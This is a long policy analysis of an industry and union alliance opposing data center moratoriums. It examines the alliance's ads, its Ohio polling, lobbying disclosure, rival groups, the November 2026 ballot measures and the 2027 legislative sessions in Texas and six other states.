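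The regional grid makes this argument stronger for some of the alliance's states. If Ohio paused construction and a project moved to the part of Indiana that is also in PJM, the data center would still add to demand in the same power market. Ohio's households could pay much the same auction prices and lose the jobs and tax revenue. Texas has less of this problem because it has its own grid, so a project that moved from Texas to Georgia would no longer add to demand in Texas.

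It is harder to say how much investment a pause drives away. Land with enough power is scarce, and each new moratorium leaves developers with fewer alternatives. AEP Ohio's halt was narrower than a statewide ban and ended with a tariff that protects other customers. About a year later, OpenAI leased its largest announced campus in the state. This suggests that a pause that leads to clear rules doesn't have to deter investors permanently, although some projects may have left central Ohio while they waited.

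Lawmakers could also deal with the rush to build without stopping construction. They could apply new rules to any data center that has no power connection on the day a bill is introduced, which would remove the reason to hurry. Developers would object that they had arranged their financing under the old terms, and some might sue. But most would probably rather pay more than wait a year, especially if they had chips on order. The Federation of American Scientists' *Standardize Data Center Development to Benefit Colorado Communities* (2026) proposes mandatory standards for Colorado without asking for a ban. The standards are meant to make data centers clean, efficient, beneficial to their communities and "flexible", which generally means able to cut their power use when the grid is short of power.

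In Colorado, State Senator Cathy Kipp, a Democrat, added an incentive to her data center bill to win over the unions, but they opposed the bill anyway. "We worked our butts off to give them what they said they wanted," she told E&E News. In Illinois, unions worked against proposed standards that would have required data centers to supply their own energy, according to Fortune. Neither case involved the alliance, and the unions may have had good reasons to dislike those particular bills. But a legislator who offers standards and still meets union opposition has little reason to give up the threat of a moratorium before the alliance says which standards it would accept.

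## How the alliance tries to change opinion

The alliance began campaigning before it published any standards. Nichols describes advertising, outreach by union members and direct work with officials. The officials matter most because they decide whether to adopt a moratorium. In states where data centers are unpopular, the ads and outreach can make it easier for officials to vote against one.

### The Texas ad

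The narrator of the alliance's Texas ad says the state "shouldn't choose between protecting what matters and building what's next" and can do both. The ad includes an appeal to Governor Abbott, who had halted approvals for new data centers in early August. *Texas Gov. Abbott defends data center pause* (Jones, 2026) reports that Abbott was worried about the power grid and water, and that President Trump called the policy a mistake. Within days Abbott was promoting the cooperation he had won from technology companies. *Gov. Greg Abbott touts tech company cooperation* (Weber, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Meta, Google and Amazon had pledged to address concerns about their energy and water use.

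One alliance member made promises in Texas about seven weeks before the launch. The ad gave Abbott a way to resume approvals without seeming to back down, because he could say he had protected the grid first. Neither the quoted line nor the alliance's name mentions AI or data centers.

The ad also addresses Texans, who can put pressure on the governor or their legislators. The Texas Tribune (2026) found at least 82 data centers, nearly 60% of those planned or under construction, in state House districts that voted for Trump and elected a Republican representative in 2024. Many of those representatives face angry constituents while Trump wants more construction, so "We can do both" is a convenient answer for them too.

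The alliance will need a different appeal for Gina Hinojosa, who succeeds Abbott as governor in January. The Texas ad is one of several, but news reports since September haven't described the others or said what any of them cost, so it's impossible to tell whether millions of Texans saw the ad or only a few people in Austin.

### Union members as advocates

The alliance hasn't published a script or schedule for its union members' outreach to state and local officials, but the IBEW ran a similar campaign in spring 2026. In a memo quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Labor Unions Divided Over Data Center Construction, AI Use*, the union called on all members "to mobilize now" and urge Congress to reject any ban on data center construction.

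The union also made a toolkit for contacting representatives, which IBEW's *‘Essential to the Future of AI’* (2026) describes. The toolkit opposes bans and calls for union jobs and for data center owners to pay their fair share so that ratepayers don't have to. The alliance proposed a similar bargain months later. Joe Zahorik, the union's political director, said that candidates and members were coming to the union for guidance, which "puts us in a position to steer the message".

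The IBEW aimed its campaign at Congress, whereas the alliance needs members to contact legislators, county commissioners and town boards. Local unions are well suited to this because a board that expects a company's lobbyist to favor the project may listen more closely to an electrician who lives in town. But construction workers often travel to large jobs, and residents may not give much weight to a speaker who will leave when the building opens.

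Unions have had some success in state legislatures. They worked against Maine's moratorium bill and the repeal of Virginia's sales tax exemption, according to the Pittsburgh news site PublicSource. SMACNA's *Labor Unions Shape State Data Center Policy Debates* (2026) credits labor with influencing or helping defeat restrictions in four states, including Pennsylvania. SMACNA represents sheet metal contractors, who benefit from the construction, and its claim could cover anything from a minor amendment to a defeated bill. In Maine, the governor seems to have cared more about the proposed project in Jay than about union opposition. But Senator Kipp told E&E News that her Colorado bill "was never going to get through without labor support".

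Union members may not agree, since an ironworker can want the work and still object to a data center next door or a higher electricity bill. Officials will also hear from unions on the other side. At a press conference with Sanders in April, Jamie Brown, co-president of National Nurses United, called the unchecked growth of AI data centers a public health crisis and a workers' rights crisis.

### Meetings with officials

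The alliance is asking officials for standards instead of a moratorium, but its request is still vague. Law360 reports that the group is seeking "common-sense" regulation, which doesn't specify what a bill should contain. The alliance would have to provide that detail in meetings, draft language or testimony.

Some of the most important meetings may happen before any public hearing, because lawmakers often draft bills before a session opens. An official who is undecided at that stage will want to know what the alliance would accept and whether voters would accept it too. So far, the alliance has answered only the second question, with its own poll.

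### What the Ohio poll measured

The alliance's poll found that 67% of Ohio respondents had an unfavorable opinion of data centers and 18% a favorable one. Nichols reports that these numbers "flip" if data centers come with promises of low power bills, new jobs and tax revenue. He doesn't name the pollster or give the poll's dates, sample size, question wording or question order. He also doesn't say whether the flip was an exact reversal or just a majority in favor.

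Public polls usually come with more detail. Bowling Green State University's *BGSU Poll* (2026) surveyed 1,000 likely Ohio voters, starting the day after the alliance launched, and has a margin of error of 3.95 points. Sampling error of that size couldn't explain a 49-point gap, so data centers probably are unpopular in Ohio. The alliance also wouldn't have wanted that result. The flip is less certain because it depends much more on how the pollster asked the question.

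People who hear that a data center pledges low bills, jobs and tax revenue will probably picture one that delivers them, so their answers measure support for a data center that keeps its promises. Suppose the reversal was exact and favorable opinion rose from 18% to 67%. If only a third of the people who changed their minds would believe the same pledge from a real company, favorable opinion would reach about 34%, which is a large improvement but still leaves data centers unpopular.

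The order of the questions can also affect the answers. If the pollster asked for a general opinion, described the benefits and then asked again, some respondents would have guessed that they were supposed to reconsider. A better test would describe the pledge to a random half of the sample and compare the two halves' opinions.

Ohio Northern University (2025) tested the effect of wording in the same state. When the question was about "data" centers, 36% supported building them and 26% opposed it, for net support of 10 points. Net support fell to minus 6 when the question said "AI" centers instead. Changing one word moved the result by 16 points, so a sentence promising three benefits could move it much further.

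Nichols's summary also doesn't mention any opposing message. In a real campaign, opponents would reply that the jobs are temporary or that the county gave away most of the tax revenue. The Center Square's *Poll*, a June survey of 2,585 registered voters, asked people to choose between two positions. Only 24% said local governments should encourage data centers because they create jobs and tax revenue and support the digital economy, while 62% said governments should be cautious. Caution is an easy answer to choose, though, and people who chose it might still approve a project with strict conditions.

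Campaigns routinely test messages this way, and the alliance's poll can help it choose one. The result suggests that many Ohioans object more to the terms on which companies build data centers than to the data centers themselves. But if opinion depends on companies keeping their promises, the poll supports enforceable standards more than pledges. Ohio's tariff for data centers already enforces part of the promise on electricity. The poll doesn't show how people would respond to such a rule, which might persuade them more than a pledge.

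### What independent polls have found

National polls show that most Americans don't want a data center nearby, and opposition has grown quickly. The energy news company Heatmap has asked the same question four times in a year, according to NationofChange's *Three-quarters of Americans would oppose a data center near their home* (2026). In August 2025, 43% of the public supported a nearby data center and 42% opposed one. Opposition reached 51% by February 2026 and 75% in August. Strong support fell from 13% to 4% over the year, TechRadar reports.

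The largest technology companies signed the White House pledge on electricity costs in March, between the last two of those figures. Opposition then rose by 24 points in about six months. This doesn't prove the pledge failed, since opposition might have risen even more without it. But a real pledge may persuade fewer people than one in a poll question, which every respondent hears. Many voters never hear about a real pledge, and some who do won't believe it.

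The Annenberg Public Policy Center found a smaller increase, from 49% in the spring to 61% in its next survey. Americans' expectations about AI hardly changed over the same period, so people seem to have turned against data centers for reasons other than a new fear of AI. This is mildly encouraging for the alliance, which wants to negotiate over local terms.

Some of the differences between polls come from the answer choices. Annenberg let people say they neither supported nor opposed a local data center, and 25% did. Of the rest, 81% were opposed. Other pollsters mention AI in the question. The University of Virginia's *Data Center Opinion Project* asked more than 3,200 adults about "a new data center in your local area to support artificial intelligence". A July poll for Politico, reported in the Washington Examiner's *Democrats lead opposition to data centers*, specified a distance of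 three miles and found a wide gap between the parties.

| Poll | Date | Subject of the question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heatmap, in NationofChange | August 2026 | A new data center near where you live | 75% oppose |
| Decision Desk, in TechRadar | 2026 | Data centers near your home | 69% oppose |
| Quinnipiac, in The Texas Tribune | March 2026 | An AI data center in your community | 65% oppose |
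| University of Virginia | No date given | A new data center for AI in your local area | 65% oppose, fewer than 20% support |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | After spring 2026 | New data centers in your area, with a neutral option | 61% oppose, 14% support |
| Politico/Public First, in Washington Examiner | July 2026 | Data centers within 3 miles of home | 53% of Harris voters and 33% of Trump voters oppose |

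In Ohio, the alliance asked people their opinion of data centers in general. None of these questions asks quite that, and none asks about a moratorium. Someone can oppose a data center nearby and still think the state should allow them elsewhere. In a poll in Oregon, which isn't one of the alliance's states, two-thirds of voters supported temporarily blocking new data centers for AI, and nearly 75% opposed tax breaks for them (VanderHart, 2026). If voters in the alliance's states feel the same way, a legislator who votes for a moratorium has little to fear from the general public, even if unions oppose it.

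In Ohio, 82% of voters believe that AI and data centers are driving up household energy costs, according to the Ohio Environmental Council's *OEC Ohio Survey Results 2026* (2026). The poll may overstate this share because an advocacy group sponsored it and the statement it tested mentioned a harm but no benefit. Even if the true share is well below 82%, the alliance's promise addresses a very common worry. But the alliance must also persuade people who already believe that data centers do the opposite of what it promises.

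The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that a Quinnipiac poll published in July found 56% of Pennsylvania voters approved of Governor Shapiro overall, but only 24% approved of his handling of data centers. In August he announced what he called the "strictest guardrails in the nation". A new poll on the same question would test the alliance's theory better than its Ohio survey, because voters would be judging rules a governor had actually announced.

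Promises about electricity prices may also be the wrong ones to emphasize. In a November 2025 survey of 1,000 Americans, reported by Harvard's Salata Institute, support for a data center depended more on its expected effects on quality of life than on electricity prices. Stephen Ansolabehere, who designed the survey, said people judge data centers like other large industrial projects, "as a mix of benefits and burdens". Quality of life can include noise, traffic and how a place looks, but none of the three pledges Nichols lists from the alliance's poll deals with noise or traffic. The survey took place before much of the 2026 rise in opposition, so electricity bills may matter more now.

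### What disclosure rules would reveal

Lobbying reports can show a fair amount about direct contact with officials. Spotlight PA (2026) used federal filings to show that the Data Center Coalition spent more than $500,000 on federal lobbying in one quarter, including $50,000 specifically on data centers. The filings also showed which parts of the government it had contacted, but they don't record what a lobbyist offered or what an official said in reply.

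State rules vary, and they cover some of the alliance's activities much better than others.

| Activity | Would state lobbying reports show it? | Where else it might appear |
|---|---|---|
| A paid lobbyist meets a state legislator | Usually, though some states don't require the lobbyist's pay | The official's calendar or emails |
| A paid lobbyist meets a town or county official | Often not | Local registers, meeting minutes |
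| An ad urges the public to press an official | Only in some states | Online platforms' ad libraries |
| Union members contact officials as unpaid volunteers | Generally not | Public comments, hearing records |
| The alliance pays for a poll | Usually not | Only if the alliance releases it |

Pennsylvania is one of the stricter states on advertising. Its lobbying law covers efforts to get the public to influence officials, so the cost of an ad like the one in Texas should be included in a quarterly total reported there. Ohio's filings could show that the alliance had hired a lobbyist, but they generally leave out how much clients pay.

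Election reports probably wouldn't cover the Texas ad if it didn't urge people to vote for or against Abbott, even though he was on the ballot when the alliance released it.

The unions have to disclose more than the companies do. Large unions file annual financial reports with the US Department of Labor that generally itemize payments of $5,000 or more. Anyone could look up a substantial payment to the alliance from the IBEW or the ironworkers, but no equivalent report would show what OpenAI or Blackstone paid.

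## Other industry groups and the November 2026 votes

Several national groups were already campaigning for data centers when the alliance launched, and another appeared six days after the November elections. They differ from the alliance mainly in whom they try to persuade and how much they have to disclose.

| Group | Legal form | Known members or donors | Money made public | Main target and method |
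|---|---|---|---|---|
| The alliance (September 2026) | Not public | OpenAI, SoftBank, Blackstone, QTS, five unions | "Multimillion-dollar" budget | State and local officials, through lobbying, union members and ads |
| Data Center Coalition (2019) | Trade association | Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Oracle and others | $2.5 million in revenue in 2023 | All levels of government, through lobbying, testimony and state ad campaigns |
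| AI Infrastructure Coalition (November 2025) | Not given at launch | Google, Meta, Microsoft, QTS, ExxonMobil, utilities | None | Federal policy, through advocacy in Washington |
| Leading the Future (August 2025) | Super PAC | Marc Andreessen, Ben Horowitz, Greg and Anna Brockman | About $126 million raised by 29 October 2026 | Races for Congress, through election spending |
| Build American AI | 501(c)(4) group | Tied to Leading the Future's donors | About $50 million in cash in August 2026 | Voters in battleground states, through issue ads |
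| Data Centers Work (November 2026) | 501(c)(4) group | Not named | None | Residents, local officials and reporters, through its website |

The Data Center Coalition does the most conventional lobbying. By September 2025 it had 15 full-time staff and was active in states from Georgia to Oregon, according to Tech Policy Press. It recently spent more than $500,000 on federal lobbying in a single quarter, so its revenue has probably grown a lot since 2023. It asked Georgia's governor to veto a bill that would have halted tax incentives for data centers, and he did. It also lobbied to keep Ohio's sales tax exemption, and Governor Mike DeWine vetoed a provision that would have stopped the state from granting new exemptions.

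The AI Infrastructure Coalition works mostly in Washington, where it promotes President Trump's AI Action Plan. Its executive director, Brian O. Walsh, previously led two Republican campaign groups, and its co-chairs are former senator Kyrsten Sinema and former Republican congressman Garret Graves, Axios reported when the coalition launched. Trump's plan will probably be harder to advance in the new Congress, which Democrats will control.

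Build American AI comes closest to the alliance's message. It argues that companies should pay for the power and infrastructure they use, and in August it named Colorado, Georgia and Texas as models for other states. It plans to expand its campaign as legislatures draft bills for 2027, according to Axios, so the two groups may soon be trying to persuade the same lawmakers. Leading the Future, Build American AI's allied super PAC, wants light regulation and a single national AI rulebook that would override state laws. The rulebook wouldn't necessarily cover zoning or electricity prices, but state legislators may not trust an industry that asks them to write rules while also seeking national ones that would override state laws.

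Data Centers Work launched on 9 November 2026 under Cory Custer, a former deputy chief of staff to Mississippi's governor. According to Everett (2026), in *Data Centers Work*, the group describes its backers only as organizations that want citizens and local leaders to have accurate information. Unlike the alliance, it has already named a law it likes. That law, in effect in Alabama since 1 October, requires the state's largest new data centers to cover the full added cost of serving them, including new power plants and fuel, and the state's utility commission reviews each contract. It goes further than Ohio's tariff, which covers only the delivery of power.

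Some of the group's other evidence is national figures, which can hide large local effects. The group cites a study that found households paid about 6% less for power from 2015 through 2024 than they would have without data centers. It also points out that golf courses use 31 times as much water as data centers.

None of the other groups' named members is a union, so the alliance is the only group known to have union members it can send to local officials.

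### OpenAI's role and Greg Brockman's donations

OpenAI belongs to the alliance as a company. The AI Infrastructure Coalition didn't list it as a member at launch, and OpenAI's best-known link to Leading the Future is personal donations from its president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna. The couple initially promised $50 million, according to *OpenAI President Reportedly Pulls Support From Controversial AI Super PAC* (Yildirim, 2026).

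Brockman has since told OpenAI's staff that he does not plan to give the second $25 million, calling the matter "so much of a distraction" (Stan, 2026, *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation*). The news came out within days of the alliance's launch. *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026) attributed the decision to pressure from OpenAI's employees.

Brockman gave his first $25 million to Leading the Future, which reports its donors. The ads about data centers were bought by Build American AI, which doesn't have to name its donors, so outsiders can't tell whether his money helped pay for them.

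Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. He presumably meant election spending, since OpenAI had just joined a lobbying campaign. On 5 November, two days after the elections, OpenAI published a list of commitments to the communities where it develops data centers and asked lawmakers for "clear rules for how the industry builds", according to ABC News' *Data centers took a beating in the midterm elections* (2026). The alliance's other members haven't necessarily agreed to these commitments, but officials could ask the alliance to match them.

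### The growth in federal lobbying

Cama found that more than 200 companies and groups reported lobbying the federal government on data centers in the second quarter of 2026, up from fewer than 100 a year earlier. Elizabeth Whitney, whose firm works for electric cooperatives and city-owned utilities, said nearly all of her clients had taken up the subject.

The count includes technology companies, utilities, real estate developers, construction unions and advocacy groups, so it measures interest in the subject better than support for the industry. Some utilities, for example, mainly want large customers to pay for new equipment. The count also doesn't show how much anyone spent on data centers, because companies don't divide their lobbying costs by issue. Southern Company, which owns Georgia Power, spent $3.2 million on all its federal lobbying that quarter.

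About three dozen organizations lobbied on the Ratepayer Protection Act, including Meta, Google and the utilities' trade association. Cama concluded that the lobbying hadn't stopped Congress and the administration from acting on data centers but was at least preventing a national moratorium. Lobbyists have much less influence over a local ballot measure because they would have to persuade the voters.

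### The local ballot measures of 3 November

*Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that voters decided 41 local measures on data centers on 3 November 2026, and that 40 went against data centers. In April, Ballotpedia's *Data center-related ballot measures, 2026* had listed only five for the whole year.

Ohio had 21 of the 41 measures, and Illinois had seven. The Ohio cities of Conneaut, Defiance, Oregon and Sunbury banned data centers that use more than 25 MW, and Granville, Hubbard, Urbana, Upper Sandusky and Piqua banned all data centers, according to *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026). A 25 MW limit allows fairly small data centers but rules out nearly all those built to train large AI models.

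Ten of the Ohio measures were charter amendments supported by Conserve Ohio, a bipartisan residents' movement, and all ten passed, according to *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026). A city's charter works like a local constitution, so these bans are much more durable than most of the 125 local moratoriums that Ohio already had (Rogelberg, 2026, *Ohio already has 125 local data center moratoriums*).

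Most of the reported margins were wide. One of Conserve Ohio's founders told Ruddock that measures in Sunbury, Pataskala, Urbana, Granville and Trenton had each won more than 70% of the vote. Slade, Stockton and colleagues (2026), in *The Midterms’ Biggest Loser is a Political Lesson*, counted 265,967 votes on local measures nationwide, 77% of them for restrictions. Their outlet, More Perfect Union, campaigns against large technology companies, and the article gives inconsistent totals for how many measures passed, so the percentage is approximate. Some small towns could also have had close results despite the wide overall margin.

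Earlier in the year, residents of Port Washington, Wisconsin, where OpenAI plans a $15 billion data center, voted by a narrower margin, 66% to 34%, to require public approval for large tax-financing districts. Cities often use these districts to pay for a project's roads and utilities.

In Piqua, an Ohio city of 20,000 where Meta plans a $1 billion data center, residents also recalled the mayor and two city commissioners who had backed the project. Other local officials will have noticed that a commissioner who votes for a data center and negotiates good terms can still lose office before the town sees any benefits.

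The one exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected extra review of industrial projects, including data centers. Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026) quotes a Bloomberg headline that describes a single town voting "in favor of data centers". That slightly overstates the result, because the vote was about review of industrial projects in general, and some voters may have been thinking of factories. Voters said no when the question was whether to allow data centers, as in a Nevada measure about the Eldorado Valley.

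### Why the counts of states differ

Most reports, including Trapnell's, say the measures were in 10 states, but her article describes results in only eight: Ohio, Illinois, California, Florida, Nevada, New Jersey, Wisconsin and North Dakota. She describes 34 measures, so the other seven could easily have been in two more states.

Ruddock's figure of 13 states probably covers all of 2026, because the Ballotpedia list she links to includes votes held before November. By 11 August, voters had decided four measures, all in favor of stricter limits (Ballotpedia, 2026).

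The number of measures also depends on what counts as one. Slade and colleagues count 47, also in 10 states. They call all of them moratoriums, although several were permanent bans, zoning questions or advisory votes. Redbud Consulting's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) includes a measure only if the question itself concerns data centers or the measure was written to stop one. Such rules matter for Wisconsin's November measure, which requires voter approval for any development costing more than $450 million, not just data centers. These differences don't change the overall result.

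### What the industry's spending achieved

Donnelly and Takver (2026) report in *Revealed* that Build American AI bought at least $2.54 million of television ads in Ohio, $1.5 million in Wisconsin and $1.1 million in Kansas. The Ohio ads appeared on at least 16 stations between 7 September and 21 October. One said that data centers had brought the state more than $40 billion in investment and over 95,000 jobs. The ads didn't endorse a candidate.

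The industry did poorly in those states. All 21 Ohio measures went against data centers. In Wisconsin, Democrat David Crowley had opposed any moratorium but came to support one under pressure from his Republican opponent, and then won the governorship. Kansas was still counting votes on 5 November, when Ruddock wrote that it too looked likely to elect a governor who had called for a moratorium.

Opposition might have been even stronger without Build American AI's ads, but they were only a small part of what voters saw. Campaigns spent more than $380 million on television ads that mentioned data centers, according to AdImpact figures cited by ABC News, and Democrats outspent Republicans by more than three to one. Build American AI spent about $5 million, equal to a little over 1% of the campaigns' total.

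In Ohio's Senate race, Sherrod Brown, a Democrat, called the Republican incumbent, Jon Husted, "the face of data centers" and beat him. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) reports that the cryptocurrency industry had spent $64 million to keep Brown out of the Senate. Crypto companies were mainly concerned with financial regulation, so their loss shows the limits of campaign money, but it was not a defeat for AI money and offers little evidence about how to win support for data centers.

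The AI industry's largest bet on a competitive general election was in South Carolina, one of the alliance's seven states. Two super PACs linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million supporting Darline Graham, a Republican Senate candidate who lost to Annie Andrews, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Andrews had called her "Data Center Darline". A candidate backed by the industry's money is easy to attack where data centers are unpopular, and the alliance avoids some of that risk by staying out of elections.

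Otherwise, Leading the Future mostly avoided close races in the general election, spending about $10 million, largely on safe seats. Before the vote, Sledge's *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026), as cited in Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), found that only 5% of AI super PACs' direct spending went to contested general election races. A high win rate in safe seats would therefore mean little, and the spending covered too few competitive races to show whether it works.

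Stan also cites a Fortune tally of the closest races, in which most Republicans backed by either side of the AI industry's spending fight lost. The opposing side is Public First, a network that wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing from the AI company Anthropic. If Republicans mostly lost whichever side supported them, the national swing toward Democrats probably mattered more than anything the AI groups did.

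### Where the winning candidates stand

On 5 November, Data Center Watch's *Support for Data Center Regulation Gains Ground in 2026 Midterm Elections* (2026) sorted 393 newly elected members of Congress and 34 governors by their public positions. Data Center Watch is a project of the AI security consultancy 10a Labs. The analysis used preliminary results, with several races undecided.

| Position | Congress | Governors |
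|---|---|---|
| Supports a ban or moratorium | 61 | 12 |
| Supports regulation or conditions | 246 | 20 |
| Voted for the Ratepayer Protection Act, no broader position found | 68 | Not applicable |
| Supports development, no restrictions found | 3 | 0 |
| No clear position | 15 | 2 |
| Total | 393 | 34 |

The project's headline figure is that 78% of the winners in Congress support regulation or restrictions. This includes candidates who want data centers to pay for their own power lines, which is close to what the alliance says it wants, as well as those who want a moratorium, which the alliance was set up to stop. Only 16% of the winners in Congress support a ban or moratorium at any level of government.

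The governors are a bigger problem for the alliance because more than a third support a ban or moratorium, and governors can often act without waiting for a legislature. The parties differ much more on a halt than on regulation. Half of the elected Democratic governors support a halt, but the only Republican who does is Kelly Ayotte of New Hampshire, who has proposed including a temporary pause in her state's 2027 budget.

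These are campaign positions, and some will soften in office. Two days after the election, Crowley told the Associated Press that he was considering disclosure rules, community consent and protection for ratepayers. The alliance could probably accept most of that list, but not community consent if it amounts to a veto over individual projects.

It's harder to know how many of these candidates won because of data centers. *How Democrats could unleash sweeping data center crackdown* (Edwards, 2026) cites a Newsweek analysis that found the lawmakers who most strongly supported faster data center development were the most likely to lose. But if many of them were Republicans in competitive seats, they would have been at risk in a Democratic wave anyway. Comparing members of the same party in similar districts would be more convincing.

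Polls don't settle the question either. In an NBC News exit poll, 56% of voters said AI and data centers were a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, but the Associated Press wrote that data center regulation wasn't among the top issues for most voters. Both can be true, because a voter can call several issues major and still care more about grocery prices. Many Democrats also presented data centers as a cost-of-living issue, so the two are hard to separate.

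### How far the results apply to the alliance

Data centers lost 40 of the 41 votes, but they wouldn't necessarily lose as often in other towns, because the towns that voted weren't a random sample. Residents usually gather signatures where they already oppose a project, and those who are happy with their data center have little reason to call a vote. Law360's *Ohio Voters Limit Data Centers In Ballot Question Test* notes that some of the Ohio votes concerned projects for Amazon and Meta.

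Still, broader polls suggest that the selection didn't skew the results much. A Bowling Green State University poll in October found that 71% of Ohioans favored a temporary ban on new data centers, and 76% of voters in the NBC exit poll said they would oppose one in their community. Those numbers are close to the margins in the towns that voted. But some people who support a temporary statewide pause might vote against a permanent local ban, which is a stronger measure.

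The elections weren't a fair test of the alliance. It had existed for five weeks, its founders hadn't built it for the midterms, and it planned to negotiate standards in 2027. Its members had no agreed terms to put before the voters of Piqua or Granville. The alliance would like people to choose between a ban and a data center with enforceable limits on bills, water and noise, but none of the ballot measures that Trapnell describes clearly offered that choice.

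Build American AI's ads tested at most part of the alliance's case. The ad that Donnelly and Takver quote was about jobs and investment, whereas the alliance also promised low power bills in its poll. Voters who worry about their bills may care little about construction jobs.

Even if the alliance and Ohio's legislature agreed on standards, Sunbury's 25 MW limit and Granville's ban would still be in the city charters. Developers would have to build elsewhere, win another local vote, or ask the state to override the first vote. Asking for an override would make it very hard for the alliance to present itself as a partner to local communities.

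Dan Diorio of the Data Center Coalition accepts that many of the winners promised a moratorium. "We should expect them to want to deliver on those promises," he told the Associated Press, warning that communities could lose tax revenue as a result. That warning gives a new governor a reason to hesitate, but the governor would still need something to show voters. A strict law on electricity costs might meet that need if the alliance's members are willing to support one before the governor orders a pause.

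## The alliance's seven states before the 2027 legislative sessions

All seven legislatures start new sessions in the first half of January 2027. Data center bills that failed in the last session have expired, so their sponsors have to file them again. The alliance hopes to agree on standards during 2027, but five of the seven legislatures normally finish by the end of May.

| State | Session opens | Session ends | Main rules already in force |
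|---|---|---|---|
| Texas | 12 January | 31 May | 2025 law on customers of 75 MW or more |
| Georgia | 11 January | Usually early April | Special utility terms for customers above 100 MW |
| Ohio | 4 January | Meets all year | AEP Ohio's tariff, many local bans and moratoriums |
| Iowa | 11 January | About 30 April | Time limits on the sales tax exemption |
| Pennsylvania | 5 January | Meets all year | Governor Shapiro's August order |
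| Indiana | By 11 January | 29 April at the latest | Indiana Michigan Power's tariff for large users |
| South Carolina | 12 January | 13 May | Mainly county zoning and utility review |

Texas, Georgia, Ohio, Iowa and South Carolina will also have new governors. Of the six Republican governors in the alliance's states who signed the White House pledge on electricity costs in July, only Mike Braun of Indiana will still be in office once the sessions are under way. The alliance therefore has to start again with most of the governors it hoped to work with.

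### Texas under Greg Abbott

About a quarter of the country's planned AI construction is in Texas, according to a CNN figure cited in *Texas hits brakes on data centers* (Bickerton, 2026). The real estate firm JLL expects the state to overtake Northern Virginia as the world's largest data center market by 2030, the Associated Press reports.

Tax policy helped. Texas lawmakers created a sales tax exemption for data centers in 2013 and expected it to cost at most $14 million over the next two-year budget, according to Gainey's *Texas lawmakers question whether multibillion-dollar data center tax break still benefits the state* (2026). In 2015 Abbott signed a law that extended the exemption to 20 years for the largest projects, which must invest at least $500 million and create at least 40 jobs. Axios' *Gov. Greg Abbott calls for broad data center rules* (2026) puts the cost at an estimated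 $3.3 billion for the 2028–29 budget. That figure probably overstates what Texas would gain by ending the exemption, since some companies would build elsewhere or buy less equipment.

Texas has also done little to check that companies meet the conditions of their sales tax break. By late July, it had audited only 20 of the 138 data centers that qualified and found six of those out of compliance, according to *Audits lag for Texas data centers getting sales tax break* (Cobler, 2026).

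In November 2025 Abbott was still promoting the industry, calling Texas the "epicenter of AI development" at an event with Google. By the following summer, rural Texans were objecting to new data centers and to the high-voltage lines that utilities planned to build across the countryside. *Greg Abbott lifts Texas data center pause after Gina Hinojosa win* (Mesa, 2026) reports that on 30 June 2026 Abbott called for a ban on AI data centers in rural neighborhoods and said "We must eliminate" the tax break. E&E News' *Texas data center approval halt scrambles grid plans* reports that a Fox News poll around the end of July had him only one point ahead of Gina Hinojosa, his Democratic opponent.

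On 3 August Abbott ordered the state's utility commission and ERCOT, the grid operator, to audit every data center seeking a grid connection before any could move forward. Each project had to report its tax breaks, owners, water sources and cooling technology, as well as how much of its own power it would supply and what it would do about noise and traffic, according to the Office of the Texas Governor's *Governor Abbott Directs Comprehensive Data Center Audit* (2026). Those questions cover much of what a disclosure standard would contain, and developers had good reason to answer because they couldn't get power until they did. By contrast, when the utility commission surveyed 377 data centers about their water use, only 155 answered on time.

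ERCOT had requests for about 474 gigawatts at the time, more than five times its grid's record demand. Data centers accounted for about 90% of the requests. Most of those projects will never be built, and BloombergNEF, a research firm, estimated that the audit could delay 49.8 gigawatts and cost projects up to $15 billion, according to Patel (2026), in *Texas Audit Could Delay 49.8 GW of Data Center Load*.

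The halt didn't stop data centers that generate their own power on site, or those around El Paso, which isn't on ERCOT's grid, according to the Texas Tribune (2026). Sid Miller, the Republican agriculture commissioner, called the order "all hat and no cattle" without new laws behind it, according to HPPR's *Texas governor's data center moratorium prompts calls for special legislative session* (2026).

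The Data Center Coalition said the audit could "showcase the good actors", and several companies praised Abbott's plan. Gina Hinojosa replied, "Guidelines from the governor aren't laws," and asked what would happen if the companies didn't comply, according to her campaign's *Hinojosa on Data Center Companies Supporting Abbott's Data Center Plan* (2026). The alliance will face the same question if it offers Texas voluntary standards.

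Abbott hardened his position later that month, saying the companies had "dug their own grave" and deserved the backlash. On 21 September he told the Texas Commission on Environmental Quality to halt air and stormwater permits for data centers too. This closed much of the gap for on-site power, because gas plants need air permits.

The environmental agency kept working on applications during the pause. *Texas Continued Permitting Data Centers After Abbott's Pause, Report Finds* (Baddour, 2026) reports that the watchdog groups FracTracker and Public Citizen found 35 permitting actions in the following weeks. In 14 cases the agency fast-tracked an application or assigned an engineer to it, and in 11 it approved stormwater coverage. Abbott's press secretary replied that the pause applied to approving permits, not processing them, and that "no permits have been approved". That seems to contradict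 the 11 stormwater approvals, unless he wasn't counting them because they came under a general permit the state had already issued.

Hinojosa had predicted that Abbott would lift the pause right after the election. Abbott lost on 3 November, and ten days later his office told the agency that ERCOT had finished gathering information. Permits resumed by 16 November, after a pause of only eight weeks, and OpenAI's supplier at Stargate Frontier got its gas permit within days. The larger risk for the alliance's members in Texas begins when Hinojosa takes office on 19 January.

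### What Gina Hinojosa can do in Texas

Hinojosa promised an "immediate moratorium on data centers" that would last until the legislature passes protections for Texans, and said it would apply to new permits. Developers therefore have about nine weeks to get permits between the end of Abbott's pause and her inauguration, when the moratorium could begin.

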